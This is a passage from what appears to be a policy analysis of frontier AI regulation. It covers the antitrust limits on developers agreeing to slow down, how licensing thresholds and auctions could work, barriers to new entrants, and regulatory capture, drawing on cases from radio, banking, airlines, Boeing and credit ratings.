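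The same companies also face a suit for not slowing down. In November several nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing their most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofits sued under California's law against unfair business practices. If they won, the companies would have to stop, and obeying the court order would not make them a cartel.

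### Why safety is a weak defense

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit to competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved it with less harm. Other agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means the court treats them as automatically illegal and hears no justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this category, and an agreement among developers to train fewer or smaller models looks a lot like one.

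The companies' antitrust risk depends on what they promise one another. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause similar models until the problem is solved. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but if they all sign a contract to pause, a court could find the contract illegal per se.

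In a third version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. His main point is that the commitments, notices, verification and consequences for violations that make a pause credible are also evidence a plaintiff could use to prove that the companies had an agreement with definite terms.

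Even if a court judged the companies' agreement under the rule of reason, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would limit their defense. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers to cut corners, and that people would die in unsafe buildings. Without deciding whether this was true, the Supreme Court held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and that defendants can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

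Developers make the same kind of argument for a pacing agreement, saying that rivalry makes them cut corners and so endangers the public. Their best reply is that the danger is far greater and falls mostly on people who never bought the product, so buyers can't avoid it by choosing a more careful supplier. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause more favorably if only a failed test could trigger it, but a company would have to spend years in litigation to find out.

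The engineers' case leaves room for cooperation that helps customers choose. If developers agreed on one way to measure how often a model helps with an attack, and published the results, buyers could compare models and companies could compete to score well. An agreement to limit the computing used in training would not help buyers compare models.

### Two cases about holding back technology

The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They had shared their patents without royalties, so no company gained much by being first, and had agreed not to install new devices before set dates. In 1964 the companies told California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved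 devices made by outside firms, the companies fitted controls to their 1966 cars.

The companies settled that autumn without admitting anything. A consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and required them to license existing patents to anyone for free.

In the German diesel cartel, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss a system that cleans exhaust by injecting a urea solution. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the urea tanks and on how far a car should go between refills, so each company knew that the others would not offer a bigger tank and cleaner exhaust. When the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen in 2021, it called this its first cartel decision based only on a limit to technical development. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The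 Commission also told the companies that they had been free to standardize the filler neck and to develop dosing software together.

Unlike the carmakers, who held back equipment that protected the public, AI developers in a pacing agreement would hold back a technology that might endanger the public. This would help them persuade a judge that they meant well. But delaying a training run would also withhold benefits, because the same run can make a model better both at finding new drugs and at breaking into computers.

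The car cases more closely match the other half of Amodei's second step, the common safety standards. Suppose four developers agree that each will test new models for six weeks. The standard is a minimum if any of them may test for ten weeks and advertise it. But if they also agree that nobody will test for more than six, they have done what the German carmakers did. The California episode is also a warning for regulators, because officials learned that the controls could be ready sooner only because firms outside the agreement had built them.

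### Lawful ways to slow down

According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, several existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. They leave much less room for an agreement to limit the speed of development.

| Route | Does it cover a joint limit on speed? | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | There is no joint limit | Anyone who alleges a hidden agreement |
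| Joint petition to the government | Only the request for one | Anyone harmed, if companies act before the government does |
| Justice Department review letter | Only if the department accepts it | States and private plaintiffs |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No | The government and anyone harmed |
| Defense Production Act voluntary agreement | Possibly | Plaintiffs who say a company went beyond the agreement |
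| Statute that orders a slowdown | Yes | Companies that challenge the statute |
| Exemption under EU Article 101 | Possibly | The Commission, national authorities and injured customers |

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. This is lawful because Anthropic decided it alone and did not promise it to any competitor. A public offer to slow down if others do is legally riskier. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with analysts to tell his only rival the terms on which he would end a price war. The FTC can act against such an offer even if nobody accepts it.

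In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads could jointly campaign for laws that hurt trucking companies. Developers can therefore lobby together for a legal limit on how fast the whole industry develops AI, but they can't jointly stop work to get one. In 1983 a group of lawyers in Washington refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more. The Court accepted that their cause might be good but held the boycott illegal per se.

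**Review letters.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting." The department has also considered new guidance, according to Mondaq, which suggests basing it on a 2014 statement on cybersecurity. In that statement, officials said that sharing technical details of attacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and distinguished this from sharing prices or plans for output. Similar guidance for AI would easily cover a report that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards, but not a planned release date. Guidance and letters can influence judges, but they don't bind the states or private plaintiffs such as the *Buist* subscribers.

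Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge registered joint ventures by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. Four developers could use the act to set up a laboratory for safety tests. But the act does not cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, unless the restrictions protect confidential information, and a pacing agreement consists of such restrictions.

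Under the Defense Production Act, the president can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps the national defense, and a company that follows the agreement has a defense in antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the government used this power to coordinate supplies of protective medical equipment. Using it to restrain production would be unusual, and a president who calls the danger a hoax is unlikely to try.

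If Congress passed a statute ordering developers to stop at a certain threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear because, as Felstead points out, obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that limit technical development. It exempts some that bring progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided the restrictions are necessary and the companies still face real competition. In 1999 the Commission used this exemption to let makers of washing machines jointly stop selling the least efficient ones. It estimated the benefit to society at more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. European law is therefore more open than American law to arguments about public benefits. But since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they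 learn whether they were right only if somebody challenges them.

### Limits that a regulator sets

A licensing law can slow every developer without an agreement among them. Suppose four licensees each double the computing power they use for training every six months, and the law lets an agency restrict that growth. The agency hears from each company, weighs the evidence and orders all four to double no more than once a year. The SAFE AI Act draft would give officials this kind of power. No licensee has promised anything to another, so section 1 has nothing to prohibit.

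Suppose the four companies work out the same limit among themselves and ask the agency to adopt it. The joint request is lawful, and so is obeying the limit once it becomes a binding rule. But if the companies start following the limit before the agency decides, they are acting on a private agreement until then.

The riskiest version is for the companies to agree on a limit, send it to the agency and treat its silence as approval. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), title insurers had set prices together in several states, where the prices took effect unless officials objected. The Supreme Court held that the insurers could be immune from antitrust law only if officials had actually reviewed the prices. *Ticor* concerned state regulators, but the Court had been just as strict about federal ones. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline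 to support prices said that Roosevelt administration officials had known and approved. The Court answered that Congress had provided a formal way to get approval and the companies had not used it.

Congress could make private agreements to slow down lawful. Ocean shipping lines, for example, may file certain agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission, and once these take effect the antitrust laws don't apply to them. A similar clause in an AI licensing law would let developers set their own limit on the pace of development and leave officials to object if they noticed a problem. If an agency set the limit instead, it would have to understand the technology well enough to choose a number. It would depend on the companies for much of that knowledge, but it could take their evidence separately and compare it.

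Evaluators who work for several companies could also pass commercial plans between them. If a tester inside OpenAI learns that a training run will finish in March, the regulator may need to know, but Anthropic doesn't. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that developers are already guarding their secrets and have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. A license could require full access, make evaluators report to officials, and ban them from passing commercial plans to other licensees.

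The White House accord has no statutory basis. If its signers agree on minimum safety controls, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and find that the agreement benefits customers. If they also agreed at those meetings to a common limit on training computing, they could not rely on the accord to protect them from antitrust liability, even if officials attended.

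## Who gets a license and how newcomers get in

An agency that limits every licensed developer first has to decide which developers need a license. Congress could base the requirement on the computing power used to train a model, the money a company spends or earns, what a model can do, or the company as a whole. The choice determines which developers are exempt and how early a newcomer has to deal with the regulator.

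### What should trigger the requirement

Training computation is the usual measure, because a developer can estimate it before a run starts. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it that September. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These models improve when they use more computing to answer a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

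The count can also be disputed. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or let a model keep learning after its release. Lawmakers would have to specify which of these operations count. Two states could reach different totals for the same model, and a developer just under the line would have reason to prefer the smaller one.

A fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated. Suppose Congress sets it at 10²⁶ operations when training the best model takes exactly that many and costs $100 million. Suppose also that each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third, computing gets 30% cheaper, and frontier runs grow 4.1-fold. After t years, a developer can match the original model with 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ operations.

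| Years after the law | Operations to match the original model | Cost of a run at the threshold | Operations for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $100 million | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $70 million | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $49 million | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $34 million | 6.9 × 10²⁷ |

In the third year, a company can build the model that worried Congress for about $1.3 million without a license, while another company needs a license for a $34 million run that is a sixty-ninth the size of a frontier run. Officials could update the threshold, but they would have to know its purpose. They would need to divide it by three every year to keep covering the original capability, or multiply it by 4.1 every year to keep covering only the leaders. By the third year, the two resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of nearly 1,900.

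The case for a licensed oligopoly depends on controlling capabilities while they are new, which favors the rising threshold. Congress could set the threshold by a formula, such as a tenth of the largest training run any licensee has reported, to avoid amending the law every year. Models like the original would then need no license, though open-weight models would probably have matched it by the third year anyway.

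A trigger based on measured capability tracks the danger more closely. But a developer often can't tell what a model will be able to do until after training, so it wouldn't know in advance whether it needed permission to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is a worse problem that the rule would reward developers for not testing for dangerous abilities, since a company that doesn't test for them won't find them.

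### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers instead of models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. They don't argue for licensing in particular, and say the same spending threshold could be used to impose anything from disclosure rules to the kind of supervision that nuclear plants receive.

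Supporters of licensing developers rather than individual models mainly argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A thief may steal a training method, or an employee may sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer may also have a very capable model that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker one that does, and the risk comes from using them together. American bank regulation already depends largely on the institution, whereas drug regulation starts from the product. A drug takes years to develop and then stays the same, but a bank or an AI developer can quickly become riskier.

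A company could try to escape licensing by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Banking and labor law already have tests for treating firms under common control as one, and this would be easy to spot in such a small industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous models may also come from companies well behind the frontier, and they have no good answer beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

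With a high spending trigger, a newcomer can hire, experiment and sell for years before it needs a license. A trigger that also requires revenue, as the "large developer" tier of the July FRONTIER Act does, is even more lenient but less sensible, because a company with $3 billion from investors and no customers would not meet it.

The triggers work better together. Company spending could determine who needs a license, with a computing threshold to catch cheap training runs that use a lot of computing power. Capability tests could determine what a licensee has to do. A developer would gain nothing by avoiding the tests, because that would breach its license.

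### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

If the number of licenses is capped, someone has to choose among qualified applicants. The United States has tried most ways of choosing in licensing radio frequencies. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, describes that history.

In the early 1920s the US commerce secretary gave a radio license to everyone who applied and restricted only the frequency, location and hours. A court ruled in 1926 that he had no legal basis for the restrictions, and stations drowned one another out until Congress created a regulator the next year. AI models don't interfere with one another, so the history of radio is little help in deciding whether to cap the number of AI licenses, but it is quite useful for deciding how to hand them out under a cap.

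From 1927, rival applicants argued in comparative hearings about who would best serve the public interest. When several were plainly competent, officials had only small differences by which to choose between them. In RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*, a founder of the mobile industry's trade association recalls stories of applicants winning a market by a single cell site. In broadcasting, the FCC favored owners who would run their own stations. In 1993 a federal court found that preference "arbitrary and capricious," and the agency froze all its comparative cases.

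Lotteries were supposed to be faster, and Congress allowed them in 1982 on the theory that it didn't matter which qualified applicant won. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licenses, many from people with no plans to run a phone network. New America's *The Art of Spectrum Lobbying* (2007) mentions dentists and accountants among them. Some winners resold their licenses for tens of millions of dollars, so phone companies still paid a market price, but to speculators.

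Congress authorized auctions in 1993. The FCC (1999) later compared the average time each method took. The third column shows how much the computing for a frontier AI model would grow in that time at 4.1-fold a year.

| Method | Average time to award | Growth in frontier computing meanwhile | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing | 720 days | 16-fold | Trivial differences decided cases |
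| Lottery | 412 days | 5-fold | Speculators entered |
| Auction | 233 days | 2.5-fold | Some winners couldn't pay |

The FCC reported to Congress that more than three-quarters of Americans lived in markets with at least five mobile operators, and that the average monthly bill had fallen from $61 in 1993 to $39 in 1998. But the FCC had run the auctions and Congress had authorized them, so the agency had reason to present them well. The government had also released more frequencies in those years, which would have lowered prices under any method of awarding licenses. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that auctions did little or no harm to prices and competition, but called the evidence on small businesses "less clear."

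Congress told the FCC to make sure that small firms, rural phone companies, and firms owned by women or minorities won licenses. By 1997, 484 of 608 winners came from these groups, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The policy was less successful at creating new competitors. The FCC reserved one large block of mobile licenses for such firms and let them pay over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. They bid $1.35 per person per megahertz, against $0.51 in the earlier unreserved sale. Two winners defaulted immediately, and another sought bankruptcy protection owing $1.3 billion on 43 licenses.

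NextWave, the biggest winner, also went bankrupt. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that the FCC couldn't cancel its licenses just because it had stopped paying for them. The licenses went unused during years of litigation. A bankrupt AI developer would be more dangerous than unused spectrum, so an AI law would need to let the regulator suspend a company on safety grounds even if its creditors object.

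### The British and Dutch phone auctions

In 2000 several European governments auctioned similar licenses for third-generation mobile phone networks. Revenue ranged from €20 per person in Switzerland to €650 in Britain. Klemperer (2001), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, attributes much of the difference to how easily newcomers could win.

| Sale | Licenses | Existing operators | Newcomers that bid | Newcomers that won | Euros per person |
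|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, spring 2000 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 650 |
| Netherlands, July 2000 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 170 |
| Denmark, September 2001 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 95 |

In its 2000 auction of five 3G mobile licenses, Britain reserved the largest for a newcomer. No company could win more than one, so the four existing operators could not have taken all five even without that reservation. Nine newcomers bid, and the auction raised €39 billion.

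The Dutch government copied the British rules, in which bidding rises until nobody will go higher, but the Netherlands had as many existing operators as licenses. In a rising auction, a strong company can always outbid a weaker one. The existing operators already had customers, brands and masts, so an outsider could expect to spend money preparing a bid and then lose. The strongest outsiders partnered with existing operators. The one independent newcomer, Versatel, stopped after an operator threatened to sue it for damages if it kept bidding. The government raised less than €3 billion, after forecasting almost €10 billion.

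Denmark was in the same position as the Netherlands but held its auction later, after telecom shares had collapsed. It used sealed bids, so existing operators couldn't see what they had to beat, and an outsider could hope that one of them would bid too low. A newcomer won a license, one existing operator failed to get one, and the revenue was almost double what most analysts expected.

Klemperer helped design the British auction, so he is partly judging his own work. But he published his argument about auctions with as many licenses as incumbents before the Dutch sale. Falling share prices explain some of the later results, but not the Dutch result, since that sale came only a few months after the British one.

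Germany let the bidders decide the number of licenses. It sold twelve blocks of frequencies, enough for four large networks or six smaller ones. The two dominant operators did not bid the price high enough to drive out a rival, and six companies won. Klemperer objects that this kind of design makes the number of competitors depend on the bidders' profits instead of on what is good for customers.

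Three companies now lead in AI. If the United States auctioned three licenses by rising bids, outsiders would have little reason to take part, as in the Dutch sale. A fourth license and sealed bids would give them a reason. The law would also have to stop existing licensees from buying the fourth license to keep it out of use. Suppose three companies share $60 billion a year in operating profit, and a fourth would push prices down so that four companies shared $52 billion. The newcomer would earn $13 billion a year before its own costs, while the other three would lose $7 billion each, or $21 billion in total. Together, the three could therefore afford to outbid the newcomer.

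An auction for AI licenses has another flaw that phone auctions lack. A bidder that plans to spend $2 billion a year less on safety than a rival can offer up to $10 billion more for a five-year license. The authority would therefore have to admit only companies that had already passed a safety review, and even then the auction would favor the company that passed by the smallest margin. The authority could weigh safety directly in a hearing, but at the old FCC's pace it would be judging systems two years out of date. This is a strong argument for not capping the number of licenses, since the authority would then only have to decide whether each company is safe enough.

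### New banks after 2008

A licensed industry can have almost no new entrants even when the number of licenses is not capped. An American bank needs a charter, and federal insurance if it takes insured deposits, but no law limits the number of banks. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, count an average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006, but the average from 2010 to 2024 was below seven.

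Many bankers blamed the rules that followed the financial crisis. In 2009, for example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began requiring new banks to keep to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three. But the Federal Reserve had also cut interest rates to nearly zero, which hurts new banks most because they have no older loans at higher rates and keep a large share of their money in short-term funds.

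In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) modeled where and when banks opened between 1976 and 2013 and estimated that at least 75% of the decline in new banks would have happened without any new regulation. It is unclear how much of the rest was due to regulation, because the new rules arrived at the same time as the weak economy and the model can't fully separate their effects. Existing banks also cut back sharply on opening branches in new areas, which rules for new banks can't explain.

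New banks didn't return when interest rates rose. The FDIC had gone back to three years in 2016, and by July 2023 the Federal Reserve had raised its rate above 5% and small banks were earning more. Jones and colleagues, with data up to 2023, conclude that technology was the main cause, though regulation and economic growth also mattered. Large banks can spread the cost of software over more customers, and online banking lets them serve towns where somebody might once have opened a new bank.

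Their evidence is one national figure per year, and spending on information technology rose through most of the period along with many other things, so it is uncertain how much technology contributed. But neither study identifies regulation as the main cause. AI developers have even larger economies of scale than banks, so a few years without newcomers would not prove that a licensing law had kept them out.

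### A license that lets newcomers in

Each licensing provision that would help a start-up with $3 billion from investors catch up with the leading developers would also reduce safety.

The number of licenses would have no cap, so the authority couldn't refuse the start-up because the market had enough developers. But if four licensees became eight, inspections would need 400 specialists instead of 200, at the earlier figure of 50 per company. In the earlier theft example, the yearly chance that at least one company has its weights stolen would rise from 34% to 57%. The companies would probably also race harder, unless the authority could limit their speed.

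To keep licenses affordable for newcomers, fees could scale with revenue and testing with risk. If licensees paid 0.5% of revenue for inspection, a start-up with $100 million in sales would pay $500,000, while a company with $40 billion would pay $200 million. Tests could be short for a model no more capable than one that anyone can download, and long for a model at the frontier. But officials might treat a small company as a small risk. Security rules should depend on what a thief could do with the model, however little the company earns.

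A provisional license would let the start-up train models up to a set level of capability and sell to a limited number of customers, without publishing weights. After a year of clean inspections, it would get a full license. Society would bear some risk while the company learned. A longer trial would reduce that risk but make investors wait longer, which is why some bankers objected to the seven-year rule.

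Few start-ups can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, but licensees could share a public laboratory that does. If it cost $300 million a year and six licensees split the bill equally, each would pay $50 million. Because every model would face the same tests, a danger the laboratory overlooked would go undetected in every model, so licensees should also have to run tests of their own. The laboratory would attract spies unless its staff tested each model on the developer's computers and never held a copy.

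**Public computing.** A start-up that could use government computers would not have to rent from a cloud company that sells a competing model. But this would also add another competitor to the race that licensing is meant to restrain. As a safeguard, the government could monitor training runs on its computers as they happen and stop them.

**Fixed decision deadlines.** Suppose the start-up spends $50 million a month while it waits. A six-month delay would use up a tenth of its capital, so an agency could put it out of business by not deciding. But if a missed deadline meant approval, an unchecked model could go on sale. As a compromise, the start-up could continue at its provisional level after a missed deadline and ask a court to order a decision. Inspectors may still approve models they haven't finished checking to meet a deadline, so the law could allow one extension if the agency publishes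 its reasons.

**Expiry and renewal.** With a five-year term, a company must show every five years that it still deserves the license. Challengers could contest the renewal of a broadcast license, but the FCC favored stations with a decent record, and challengers almost never won. One station owner had to search 14,000 pages to answer one of 299 questions. An AI licensee should therefore have to meet the current standard at renewal, without having to beat a rival. A company that loses its license still has its model weights and may soon lose the staff who guard them, so its security duties would have to outlast the license.

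**Review of mergers.** Admitting newcomers achieves little if the leaders then buy them. The newcomer in the British phone auction became Three, which merged with Vodafone's British business in 2025, leaving the country with three networks. The review should also cover deals that stop short of a merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid to license its technology, without buying the company. Blocking the sale of a start-up that is running out of money can reduce safety, since the start-up may cut security to survive. The authority could let it sell to a company outside the leading group.

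### A careless newcomer and an indispensable incumbent

The licensing system comes under most strain when a start-up and an incumbent apply at the same time. The start-up has $3 billion, talented researchers and hardly any security staff. The incumbent is seeking renewal after several serious incidents, and the armed forces run part of their logistics on its models.

If officials refuse the start-up and renew the incumbent, they are applying the standard only to companies they can do without. The start-up could also sue, because American courts expect an agency to explain why it treats similar cases differently. If officials admit the start-up because it is no worse than the incumbent, the worst licensee's performance becomes the standard for later applicants.

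Holding only newcomers to a strict standard would also be a mistake. When Congress set pollution limits for new power plants in the 1970s, it exempted most existing ones, and their owners kept the old, dirty plants running longer. An AI law that excused established developers would protect them from competition and leave the largest risks unaddressed.

A better answer is to license the training of new models separately from the running of existing ones. Officials could renew the incumbent's license to serve its customers, so military logistics would keep working, but suspend its training until inspectors were satisfied. A six-month suspension would set it back about 7 points on Epoch AI's index, more than the gap between the first and third companies in September 2026. The threat would be credible because carrying it out wouldn't harm the government's own operations.

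The start-up could get a provisional license limited to capabilities that open-weight models already offer, so a theft would add little danger. To go beyond that limit, it would have to hire a security team and withstand a simulated break-in. This is slower than its investors would like, but the incumbent would have to pass the same test to resume training. The authority should also require any agency that depends on a licensee to keep a second supplier ready, or the same problem would arise at the next renewal.

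### How much entry is enough

A market is contestable if newcomers can easily enter it and displace established firms. In the theory that the economist William Baumol and his colleagues developed around 1980, the mere threat of entry can keep prices down, provided that newcomers can get their money back if they leave. A developer can't recover what it has spent on a training run, so officials would need to see newcomers actually enter, in addition to using the price tests described earlier.

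Entry rates in banking are a poor benchmark for frontier AI licensing. Before 2008, new banks peaked in each business cycle at about 2.5% of all banks a year. With four licensees, even that rate would mean only one newcomer every ten years.

The industry's record before licensing is more useful. Two of the American companies near the frontier in 2026, Anthropic and xAI, were founded in 2021 and 2023, which is roughly one newcomer every three years. If newcomers arrived at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none would be 37% over three years, 14% over six and 5% over nine. A government relying on this count alone would have to go nearly a decade without a newcomer before it could conclude that its license had closed the market.

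A reasonable target would be that within any five years, at least one company that had no license at the start comes within six months of the leader and remains independent. At the old rate of entry, even an open market would miss that target about one time in five. After a single miss, officials should therefore examine evidence that is available sooner, such as how many companies applied, how long each decision took and why applicants withdrew. Decades without a new major competitor, as in American air travel before 1978, would leave little doubt that licensing was keeping newcomers out.

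Comparisons with other countries can help separate the effect of the license from the effect of rising costs, which the bank researchers struggled to do because everything changed at once. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023, as was xAI in the United States. If newcomers stopped reaching the frontier in the United States but kept reaching it in countries without a license, the license would be the most likely cause. If they stopped everywhere, the most likely cause would be the cost of computing.

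## Whether the licensed firms capture their regulator

Officials at a licensing agency may come to serve the companies that already hold licenses, which economists call regulatory capture. They can then keep newcomers out, even when the law doesn't limit the number of licenses, and may also relax the rules that protect everyone else.

### What an industry wants from the state

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because they have more reason than the public to take part in politics. If a rule adds $6 billion a year to what 300 million people pay for AI, the average person pays $20 more, too little to make anyone hire a lobbyist. If four companies split that gain equally, each gets $1.5 billion, so any one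 of them would pay for an expensive lobbying campaign alone.

Stigler listed four things an industry may seek from government: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, power over competing and complementary products, and fixed prices. A subsidy attracts new companies. If three developers split $3 billion a year equally and three more arrive, each one's share falls from $1 billion to $500 million. Control over entry avoids this problem, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek it. He cited an estimate that federal deposit insurance officials had used their power over new banks to cut the rate of entry by 60%.

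Companies can also gain influence without buying it. Officials may depend on a company for facts because only its engineers know how the product works. Officials may also come to see problems as those engineers do, if they trained with them and expect to work with them again.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people often allege capture without proving it. They ask critics to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately worked to cause the shift. Carpenter had earlier studied drug approvals, where large, established companies tend to get faster decisions. Capture could explain this, but so could an honest agency's greater confidence in companies it has dealt with before. An AI agency might approve Anthropic's models faster than a start-up's for either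 reason.

### Airlines, airliners and credit ratings

From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. It licensed the 16 large airlines that were already flying and never added another to their group. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter scheduled service and granted none. The board had no power over flights within a single state. In the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, while one from Boston to Washington, about 60 miles longer, cost $41.67.

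The airlines kept little of the extra money because they competed for passengers by adding flights, and many planes flew half empty. The board eventually began to open the market under the economist Alfred Kahn, who became chairman in 1977, despite the objections of most large airlines. Congress abolished the controls the next year.

The Boeing 737 MAX case concerns what a regulator knows more than who can enter the market. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. At Boeing about 1,500 people did this, overseen by an FAA office of about 45. Boeing had added software to the MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In an early simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to it, a delay the company itself considered potentially catastrophic. Boeing didn't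 tell the FAA about this result. Two MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the certification staff who answered reported undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX's flight-control software, so the agency was partly a victim, but it had too few engineers of its own to notice the deception.

Since the early 1970s, bond issuers have chosen and paid the agencies that rate their bonds. The government also relied on these ratings in its rules on how much capital banks must hold. The commission that investigated the financial crisis reported that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 it gave that rating to about 30 securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them.

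The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as competition from a third credit rating agency, Fitch, increased, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting defaults. An issuer that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another.

| Case | Main companies | Who did the checking | Why officials relied on the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, 1938–1978 | 16, later about 10 | Board officials | Airlines knew their own costs |
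| Boeing 737 MAX | 1 American maker of large airliners | Boeing employees | The FAA had few engineers |
| Mortgage ratings, 2000–2007 | 3 rating agencies | Agencies the issuers chose | Bank rules used the ratings |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | 3 developers | Mostly evaluators the developers chose | Developers hold the models and the expertise |

Frontier AI licensing would share features with all three cases. There are as few companies as in the ratings business, and the armed forces already use their models. Government experts often come from the developers or the same small field. Paul Christiano, who became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, had worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of its British counterpart, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither career is evidence of capture, and an agency that hired nobody with such experience would have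 to rely on what the companies told it.

### The evidence from AI so far

The United States has no agency that licenses frontier models, so there is no licensing record yet. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence the rules. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and 9 control of information. The experts mainly feared weak rules, missing rules, or rules that put some goals too far ahead of others. The study identifies routes to capture, but interviews can't show that any of them changed a policy. The leaked Anthropic bill, which would have let companies pay their own evaluators, is better evidence of what one company wanted, though Congress didn't adopt it.

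Most of the recent evidence concerns the outside evaluators a regulator might rely on. The White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor, and developers have also begun to admit embedded evaluators.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity in this area. Accenture's release gives the same amount for each company. The American Conservative reported instead that Anthropic was paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Neither announcement calls the money a fee, so the $200 million a year implied by the magazine's version is no guide to what an audit costs.

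The magazine is right that Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic funds the work directly for now and would like state or pooled funding in the long run. Before that, in December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture involving about 30,000 Accenture staff. The deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* cites. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes.

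Accenture earns money by helping its clients adopt Claude, so a damaging report on Claude could cost it sales. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture doesn't appear to meet it.

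### METR's money and access

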